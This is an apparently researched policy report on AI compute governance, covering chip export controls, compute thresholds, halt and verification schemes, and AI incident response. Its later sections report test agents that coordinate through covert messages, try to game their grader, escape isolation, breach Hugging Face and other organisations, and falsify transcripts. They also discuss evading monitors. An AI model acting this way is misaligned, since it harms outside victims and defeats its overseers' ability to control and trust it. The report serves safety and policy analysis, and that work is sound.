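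Companies are already looking for ways around the rule. Moonshot is trying harder to rent in Europe, where the rule applies, and other Chinese companies are exploring data centres in Europe and the United States through local companies with no obvious Chinese ties. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that this would be risky and that clusters large enough to train a new model would be hard to find. A company that only wants to run existing models can more easily stay below the limit by spreading the work over several unconnected data centres. The linked-sites test seems to allow this.

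### Location checks and three bills

A smuggled chip is easier to find if it can prove where it is. In one proposed method, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and returns the signed number, and the server times the round trip.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's answer reaches the server after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out Shenzhen in southern China, about 2,600 km away, because a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. Cables bend and equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum.

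The owner can delay a chip's answer but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near. A slow answer may only mean that the network is congested. A 1,000 km limit is too coarse near a border. The Chinese city of Kunming is within 1,000 km of Chiang Mai in northern Thailand, so a server in Chiang Mai would have to require a faster answer or compare results with other servers. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it on a machine elsewhere. It cannot detect renting, because a chip in Johor stays at its declared location when someone rents it.

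The Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act would write export controls on advanced chips into law, making them harder for a president to relax. The MATCH Act would press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment, and if they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to that equipment abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three in 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill included companion versions, according to the advisory on Mondaq. As of October 2026, none had become law. Any that fails to pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

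### Do controls speed up Chinese chip making?

Cutting off a customer gives it a reason to build its own supply, as Germany did in response to British control of telegraph cables. Huawei stands to gain most from US restrictions on chip sales to China. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people who spoke to Hindustan Times, and both DeepSeek and Z.AI have worked with Huawei on systems and software. If those efforts succeed, other developers will find it easier to do the same, and Washington will lose some of its influence over them.

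The usual reply is that Chinese chip makers already have enough customers. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the country's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training. When factory capacity limits output, more orders do not immediately produce more chips, and controls on lithography machines and memory make that capacity harder to expand. Huawei plans two new AI chips for 2027, but they will still trail Nvidia's best, according to both companies' published specifications.

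The objection that a rental ban pushes China towards self-sufficiency seems strongest for software and investment, where new customers bring money and engineers, and weakest for fabrication. The ban probably does have that effect, but it also takes away computing power that Chinese chips cannot yet replace. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the ban will set Chinese developers back much less than ChinaTalk's model suggests.

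### What this does about misuse and loss of control

BIS justifies the rule mostly by citing rivalry with other states. The dangers it lists, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, overlap with misuse, but BIS has in mind misuse by governments or companies working for them. Chip controls can limit both how these users train new models and how widely they use existing ones. The January change allowing some sales to China weakens both limits.

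These controls do little against a small group. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of the base model for Z.AI's GLM-5.4, takes up about 375 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. A group could run an open-weight model of that size on a single rented server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. That server is about 1% of the rule's limit, so even a Chinese group would not need a licence.

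The controls may still affect such a group indirectly, because Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models. Slower training in China could delay the next, more capable open-weight models by some months, giving defenders longer to prepare. The delay would help little if defenders didn't use it, and developers elsewhere may publish comparable models anyway. ChinaTalk also asks whether Chinese efforts to steal American model weights will intensify, which would shift the threat from chip access to the security of those weights.

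Controls on chip purchases do little to address loss of control, because an escaped agent has not bought any chips. If it later tries to rent a cluster abroad, the new customer checks might make it harder to open an account. But they screen for Chinese ownership, not for an AI system using someone else's identity, so a front company with an American owner on paper could pass.

Location checks and customer records could be more useful here than the licences, because they would help a government learn where large clusters are and who operates them. It would need to know this before it could monitor a dangerous training run or order one to stop.

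## Large training runs: thresholds, monitoring and agreed halts

Export controls affect who gets AI chips. Governments that also want to regulate how the chips are used have mostly started with the largest training runs, because few companies can afford them and they produce the most capable models. Lawmakers identify these runs with a *compute threshold*, a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) above which a model or its developer faces extra duties.

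### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the size of a pre-training run before it begins:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these models N counts only the active parameters.

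With 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Meta reported a similar figure, 3.8 × 10²⁵, for its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B. The hypothetical model would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but not the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws, so its developer would face extra duties in the EU but not under the two state laws.

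An inspector can approach the same total from the hardware. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used in training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations is a realistic rate in a large run. The November 2026 rental rule sets in at about 760 H100s. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that many chips would do

$$760 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

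about a quarter of the EU threshold. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters, assuming that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 13 months | 10 years | 1 MW |
| 11,600 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 25 days | 8 months | 16 MW |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 29 days | 140 MW |

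Limits on chips and limits on FLOP therefore have different effects. A developer with few chips can still exceed a FLOP threshold by training for longer, though a model that took more than a year to train would probably be out of date when finished. Some proposals use both limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁰ operations per second as a figure that regulators have considered for clusters, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

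Proponents favour compute thresholds because a regulator can measure compute objectively and act before a dangerous ability appears. Testing a model directly is more informative, but testers find only the dangers they think to look for. Compute is also simpler to write into law than other hardware measures, such as memory speed or the rate at which chips exchange data, although both affect how well a cluster can train a large model.

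### What a cloud company or inspector can see

The 11,600-chip run in the table would be hard to hide from whoever runs the building. It needs as much electricity as a small town for months, and the chips have to sit close together on fast connections. Pre-training also has a recognisable pattern, in which the chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and start again. Meta's engineers reported that when tens of thousands of chips did this at once while training Llama 3, the data centre's power draw could jump by tens of megawatts.

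Network traffic is another clue. During pre-training, most data moves between chips inside the building, whereas a chatbot exchanges many small messages with users outside. A provider can compare power and traffic with the customer's stated use. If a customer declares a chatbot service but its chips run at full load day and night with almost no outside traffic, the provider has reason to ask questions.

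None of this reveals what the model is learning. A large scientific simulation can resemble a training run, and an operator can smooth out the power swings with batteries or pointless calculations. A customer can also split its work among several providers, none of which sees the total. If someone trains an existing model further, the provider sees only the second, smaller run.

Closer monitoring is possible, but some methods are less mature. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the tools a government might use and rate how ready each one is. They rate readiness as high for monitoring or restricting a whole data centre, for example by classifying its workloads from external measurements. They rate it as low for monitoring through features built into the chip or through software on the machines, which they think an operator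 could more easily subvert.

### Why the same threshold catches less over time

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Ho and colleagues studied models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls eightfold in two years, so the model that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then take 4.5 × 10²⁴, less than half of the EU threshold.

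At the end of 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute.

Small developers may gain less from efficiency improvements than the average suggests. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues used small models to test many of the improvements made since 2012 and could explain only a small part of the estimated gain. Most of the gain seemed to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If that is right, efficiency has improved much faster for companies already near the threshold than for a group with a few servers.

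The threshold also doesn't count the compute used to run a model after training. Modern models often do better when they reason at length before answering or try a problem many times. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested AI agents on simulated cyberattacks with many steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a 400-billion-parameter model would use roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on 100 million tokens, or 1/125,000 of the EU threshold. An attacker could get the whole improvement on a rented server without training the model further.

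Reinforcement learning after pre-training creates a similar problem. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. DeepSeek turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 this way. According to figures it published in 2025, this took about 147,000 chip-hours, against 2.8 million for V3, so a large gain in reasoning required about 5% more chip-hours. Under European Commission guidelines from the same year, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's compute. A company that did the same to another developer's open-weight model as DeepSeek did to V3 would be well below that threshold.

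Not all reinforcement learning uses so little compute. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". A threshold can cover such a run if the law counts every stage of training, as California's does. But 6ND covers only pre-training, so the developer has to add the compute used in later stages, including the compute used to generate attempts. To an outside observer, generating those attempts looks much like ordinary use of a model.

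### Training over distant sites

A threshold is easiest to enforce when the whole run takes place in one building. In ordinary pre-training, the chips combine their results every few seconds. For a 400-billion-parameter model, each exchange involves about 800 gigabytes, which would overwhelm an internet connection. Newer methods let each site train alone for tens or hundreds of steps, then send a compressed summary of what changed.

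INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that volunteers on three continents trained in 2024, used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Its chips spent 83% of their time computing when the machines were spread across continents, and 96% when they were all in the United States. The largest run over the internet with published figures appears to be Covenant-72B, from March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

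$$6 \times (7.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Its developers reported that the chips were busy computing about 94% of the time, so communication caused little delay. That figure doesn't measure how much the model learns from each token, which can fall when sites work from slightly outdated copies of the model. A developer may then need more compute to get the same quality.

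Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of the American one. To reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, a group would need about 3,200 H100s, or 400 servers with eight chips each, if spreading them out wasted no compute. If it wasted a fifth, the group would need 500 servers. No single server would attract attention, but renting 500 through unconnected accounts would cost millions of dollars and leave many records, so this route suits a well-funded company or a state better than a small group. Frontier developers also train across several of their own data centres, but these are large buildings that an inspector can find.

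### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these problems. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute to identify the models that deserve a closer look, then decide what to do about them on other evidence. This limits the damage from a mistake. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to file a report and run some tests, which costs little compared with a large training run. A small company that stays well below the threshold doesn't have to do anything.

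A regulator can also change the compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel review it regularly and calibrate it with broad tests of ability. When a new model matched an older one using less compute, the panel would lower the threshold accordingly. The EU already lets the European Commission update its threshold without full parliamentary approval.

But a lower threshold would also cover more ordinary training runs. If the EU followed the eight-month estimate and halved its threshold every eight months for two years, it would fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 760 H100s reach in 48 days. Many more companies would then have to report, and cloud providers would find it harder to tell their training runs from other work. A lower threshold would still not catch an attacker who runs an existing model for longer.

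A threshold works better for deciding whom to inspect than for deciding what to ban. If a reporting rule misses a dangerous model, the world is roughly as safe as it would have been without the rule. A ban works only if very few dangerous models fall below the threshold for as long as the ban lasts.

### What a halt would take

Some researchers want governments to be able to stop dangerous development altogether, at least for a time. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, distinguish three abilities that governments may need: restricting training, inference and post-training. Stopping new training runs does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists, so governments would have to control who can run or modify it.

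They compare five plans, of which the first two are their own.

| Plan | What it would stop | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | Further advances, after AI has already done serious harm | Emergency shutdown, then worldwide monitoring of compute |
| Chip Production Moratorium | Production of new AI chips | Closing or inspecting the most advanced factories |
| A Narrow Path | Development of superintelligence for 20 years | Treaty, licences above compute thresholds, bans on dangerous abilities such as self-improvement |
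| Keep the Future Human | Autonomous general-purpose AI that is smarter than people | Compute limits enforced by the chips, stricter legal liability |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Projects that would destabilise relations between states | Threats of sabotage, plus export controls and security against other groups |

The moratorium is the easiest to verify, because a few dozen advanced factories make the chips and a rival can tell from satellite images and electricity use whether a factory is operating. Barnett and colleagues think it could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without any control of existing chips. That depends on acting before the world has enough chips to build dangerous AI, and in 2025 they expected the amount of AI compute to grow tenfold in two years.

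Even if chip production stopped tomorrow, many companies could use existing chips to exceed every threshold now in law. At the rate used above, the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad would together reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days, although in practice they could not all work on one run. The moratorium could still prevent the much larger runs that developers plan for later, which may be the most dangerous.

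The other plans depend on more mechanisms. Barnett and colleagues rate the technological feasibility of 35 measures. They rate 15 high because they see no technological hurdle to them, and think another 12 would take significant effort. They rate the remaining eight low, meaning the measures lack even a working prototype or a settled definition. Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres are rated high, while chips that report their own location, enforce usage rules or run only approved kinds of work are mostly rated low. The ratings cover only technology. Tracking the movements of leading researchers is also rated high because existing surveillance could do it, but it would be unacceptable or illegal in many countries.

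That measure is on the list because, if researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms during a halt, the chips outside the system become more dangerous every year. Most of the plans therefore also restrict research on algorithms, secure model weights and limit open releases. Each of these adds to the burden on lawful users, and the paper acknowledges that the measures would greatly expand international authority over AI.

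Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, focus on training. Their "Compute Pause Button" has three parts, and they expect it to fail if any one is missing. The first part consists of technical limits inside the chip. For example, a chip could have a fixed ceiling on its operations, stop when its licence expires, or exchange data only within a fixed group, so that nobody could join thousands of chips into one cluster. The second is traceability, through a worldwide register of chips with checks on buyers and a record of each transfer. The third is law, in the form of export controls, production quotas and licences.

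They compare running the system to collecting taxes. A government first sets the rules, such as what counts as taxable income. It then prevents some violations by having employers withhold tax from wages. Later, auditors look for the violations that got through, and their findings help the government revise the rules.

Hardware is the weakest part. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some mechanisms, particularly those that modify chips, are not ready for use. Even when these mechanisms are ready, they will be only in new chips, and millions of older chips will keep working for years. In the meantime, enforcement would depend on registers and inspections, which require every country with a large stock of chips to cooperate.

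### How states could check on each other

No government would halt its own developers for long if it suspected a rival was carrying on in secret. To rule that out, it would have to count the rival's chips, confirm what the declared ones were being used for and look for undeclared sites.

The chip count could start from manufacturers' sales records. Each country would declare its data centres, and inspectors would visit them to check that the number of chips matches those records. Concentrating chips in a few registered sites would make this easier. But if a country had 1.2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors lost track of just 1%, the missing 12,000 could repeat the 3.6 × 10²⁵ run in 90 days. A secret site for them would draw about 17 megawatts, which is noticeable but no more than many ordinary data centres use.

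Inspectors could check a developer's account of a training run by repeating part of it. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a Harvard doctoral student, proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and keep a record of the data. An inspector would pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training from the first and check whether the result matches the second.

Suppose a site's computing time is divided into 1,000 equal stretches and the operator has hidden forbidden work in 100 of them. If repeating a false stretch always exposes it, checking 30 at random would catch at least one with a probability of

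$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96,$$

and would add only 3% to the computing bill. The difficulty is secrecy, since the inspector has to handle the model and its data, which companies and governments guard closely. An inspection centre that both sides trusted could do the repeats without letting the files out, but somebody would first have to build one and persuade both sides to trust it.

Random checks also cannot find undeclared chips. Barnett and colleagues therefore include ordinary espionage and protected channels for whistleblowers, both of which governments could use today. A hidden project large enough to matter needs engineers, electricity and construction work, and any of these can reveal it. A state that relied on intelligence alone would find the biggest sites but miss some of the small ones. That might be enough to enforce a ban on very large runs, but not a ban on dangerous inference.

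Al Ramiah and colleagues cite nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents. Inspectors under those treaties look for materials and plants with a limited range of uses. The chips in a data centre can switch from training a forbidden model to running an online shop within a day, so inspectors would need to check what the chips are doing far more often than they visit.

### The pacing letter

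In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and institutional tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not call for a halt.

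*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 28 July, and the count soon reached 1,171. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Their request is narrower than either halt proposal and fits the finding by Barnett and colleagues that many of the tools do not yet exist.

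In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in an essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported him. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if companies agreed among themselves to slow down, US courts could treat the deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which antitrust law forbids. It adds that existing exemptions for joint research would protect them only partly. The law firm therefore considers government involvement important, and possibly new legislation.

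So far the US government has concentrated on companies' internal controls. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, they have since agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to adopt minimum control standards by 31 January 2027. These commitments do not include a slowdown, but auditors inside the companies could later help to verify one. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

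### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any halt, have at least begun to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry said they held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After their presidents met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements, which are nearly identical apart from the US term for AI.

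In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

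The incident channel is the most concrete result, but it still needs groundwork. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share, and assign technical staff to share them. He suggests one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows at present.

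Such a channel could help with loss of control, since an agent that escapes in one country may end up running on machines in the other. It does not limit training, and neither government has announced any exchange of chip counts or inspection of data centres. It could still make such measures easier to negotiate later, because officials will need a shared way to describe models and their capabilities to define a reportable incident.

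The two sides confirmed that they would next meet on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

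## Frontier developers: training, testing and internal use

A new model's developer is the first to be able to detect its dangerous abilities, because it can test checkpoints, the copies saved during training, months before customers have access. It can also read the log of every command an agent runs, and often the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. A cloud company hosting the same work sees mainly electricity use and network traffic.

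The developer can also act on what it finds by cancelling a test or a training run, and nobody can get the same model elsewhere unless the weights have leaked. Lawful users lose little, since they don't have the model yet. A frontier developer is therefore close to an ideal choke point for threats that begin with its own newest models. However, a warning may not reach someone with the authority to stop the work, and that person may not accept a delay while competitors carry on.

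### What a release rule misses

Product law usually starts to apply when a company puts a product on the market, but an AI agent can attack an outsider's computer during testing. Rules that take effect at release also don't cover internal deployment, which can begin well before release and may involve models that are never sold.

Models often run with fewer safeguards inside the company than outside it. For example, testers measuring how well a model can hack have to switch off the filters that would block the attempt. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach, giving its agents the instructions and software that coding customers get could cut their tendency to attack computers outside the assigned task to less than 1% of its level in the research set-up. The experiments were preliminary and run by the company itself, but they suggest that the same model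 can be much more dangerous in the laboratory than in the product. OpenAI had also concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on employees' coding agents, so it paid less attention to tests and training runs.

The model mainly responsible for the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A law that applied only from the day of release would not have covered it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

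In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws, on machines that it had tried to cut off from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

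OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to fool the program that marked their work. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face for the answers. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the marking worked.

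According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The table lists the main events in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
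| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken over an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's main systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected |
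| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases, tells Hugging Face and stops the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype |

The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement, but that it did not know which model was behind the attack. When it tried to analyse the attackers' 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Five days passed before OpenAI identified itself, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging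 Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI began the investigation that led it to Hugging Face only because agents had also attacked its own infrastructure. It had missed several earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. By late May, some employees knew that an agent was using the message board, but in early July the leaders of incident response did not understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI then fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests, and the agents found another within about a day. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

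OpenAI began shutting down that family of prototypes on 20 July, and by 23 July its staff reported that they had stopped all work involving it. On 29 July they found and shut down another version that was still running. A developer that wants to stop a model quickly needs an up-to-date list of every copy in use.

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Under that rule, the test would probably have stopped on 27 June, when responders already knew that the activity was real. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

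The outside investigation could not settle such questions because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside its scope, so the account of who at the company saw which warning comes from OpenAI itself. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale.

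Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI did not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. But Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, and the appeal court in his case held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but did not have to prove he intended the damage. OpenAI's staff seem to have intended neither. Criminal law that depends on a person's intent is poorly suited to this kind of event, which makes duties on the developer more important.

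### Other incidents and how long they took to surface

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour by agents in training or testing between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The article, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the real number at more than 80 and says about half the incidents reached an outside party.

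Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests dating back to April. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, but the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. One model also published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In other cases, OpenAI's agents got into the website of Australia's public health insurer, Medicare, while an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police.

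| Incident | Known delay |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI, July) | 9 days from the start of the main break-in until OpenAI told the victim |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic, July) | 72 days until anyone detected it |
| Australian Medicare website (OpenAI) | 84 days from the breach until OpenAI told Australia |
| Three organisations (Anthropic, from April) | At least three months from the earliest tests until public disclosure |
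| Gemini breach (Google, May) | About four months until Google confirmed it |

These delays measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. They show that OpenAI's nine-day delay in the Hugging Face case was unusually short. OpenAI had help, because Hugging Face is a technology company with its own monitoring and had already published an account of the attack. A police department that receives one false tip has much less reason to suspect an AI test.

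Outside testers can sometimes find such behaviour before it harms anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release in a fully simulated network, with the model's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute published this result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. The institute depends on developers for early access and has no legal power to block a release.

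### The ten US practices

On 16 October 2026, the US national standards institute (NIST), electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) jointly published guidance for such events, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It is meant mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. All ten practices are voluntary.

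The table lists some of the steps under each practice, taken from the fuller accounts in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Stage | Practice | Examples of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give each agent only the access its task needs; restrict ways to copy weights |
| Prepare | 2. Staff and organisation | Hold drills; start or resume work only if senior leaders accept the risk |
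| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Set each agent's boundaries; watch the model, its software, its machine and the network |
| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Keep agents away from logs; test whether they can fool the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve weights, logs and even the actions that controls blocked |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones |
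| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those used only as a stepping stone |
| Report | 9. Government | Make the reports that the law requires; volunteer details of incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

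Several of these would have changed events at OpenAI. The sixth would have stopped the test on 27 June. The seventh would have required more than a repair before the restart on 7 July, because the agencies tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. The seventh also addresses a problem specific to AI, which is that a model trained not to repeat what the monitors caught may learn to avoid the monitors instead. The agencies therefore ask developers to recover in ways that do not make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

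Shutting down an AI agent may still be difficult. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many connected services. They suggested also cutting off the agent's permissions and credentials.

The agencies want to prevent what they call an "SI control incident" ("SI" is the US government's term for AI). In such an incident, one or more agents take significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the operator's stated or implied limits on the task, or the operator's means of supervising it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

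The definition addresses a complaint from industry. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, reviewed companies' submissions to NIST and found that Anthropic and Microsoft considered the existing federal definitions unsuitable for harm caused by an authorised agent. Those definitions treat a computer system as the target of an incident, but in a control incident the AI system is the source.

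It leaves out cases in which an attacker takes over an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. It also leaves out models secretly trained to misbehave and all deliberate misuse by the operator. The break-ins by Anthropic's models are harder to classify because the company had told the models to attack what it thought was a simulation. Their actions were arguably instructed, even though nobody wanted the result.

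Distinguishing a hijacked agent from one that strays on its own helps investigators who are looking for a cause, because the two need different repairs, but it is less useful in the first hours of an incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether a criminal was directing the agents that had attacked it, and it had to respond the same way either way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, which may fill part of the gap.

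The Mitiga executive mainly criticises the document for addressing AI developers and not the organisations their agents break into. None of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent when it was affected. This is a fair description of the audience, but the eighth practice does ask developers to notify victims and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. The document does not advise victims on how to prepare for an attack or detect one themselves. He recommends that they keep their own records of which accounts and access keys an agent uses, because they cannot see the agent's reasoning from outside the laboratory and the agent may tamper with its own logs. His company has a commercial interest in this advice, but the Hugging Face case supports it, because the victim's own monitoring found the attack.

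The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, which would matter if a victim sued. It also advises companies to have lawyers direct incident investigations where appropriate, to keep the findings confidential. If many companies do this, victims and other developers may learn less from each incident than the agencies hope.

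### Who can order a stop

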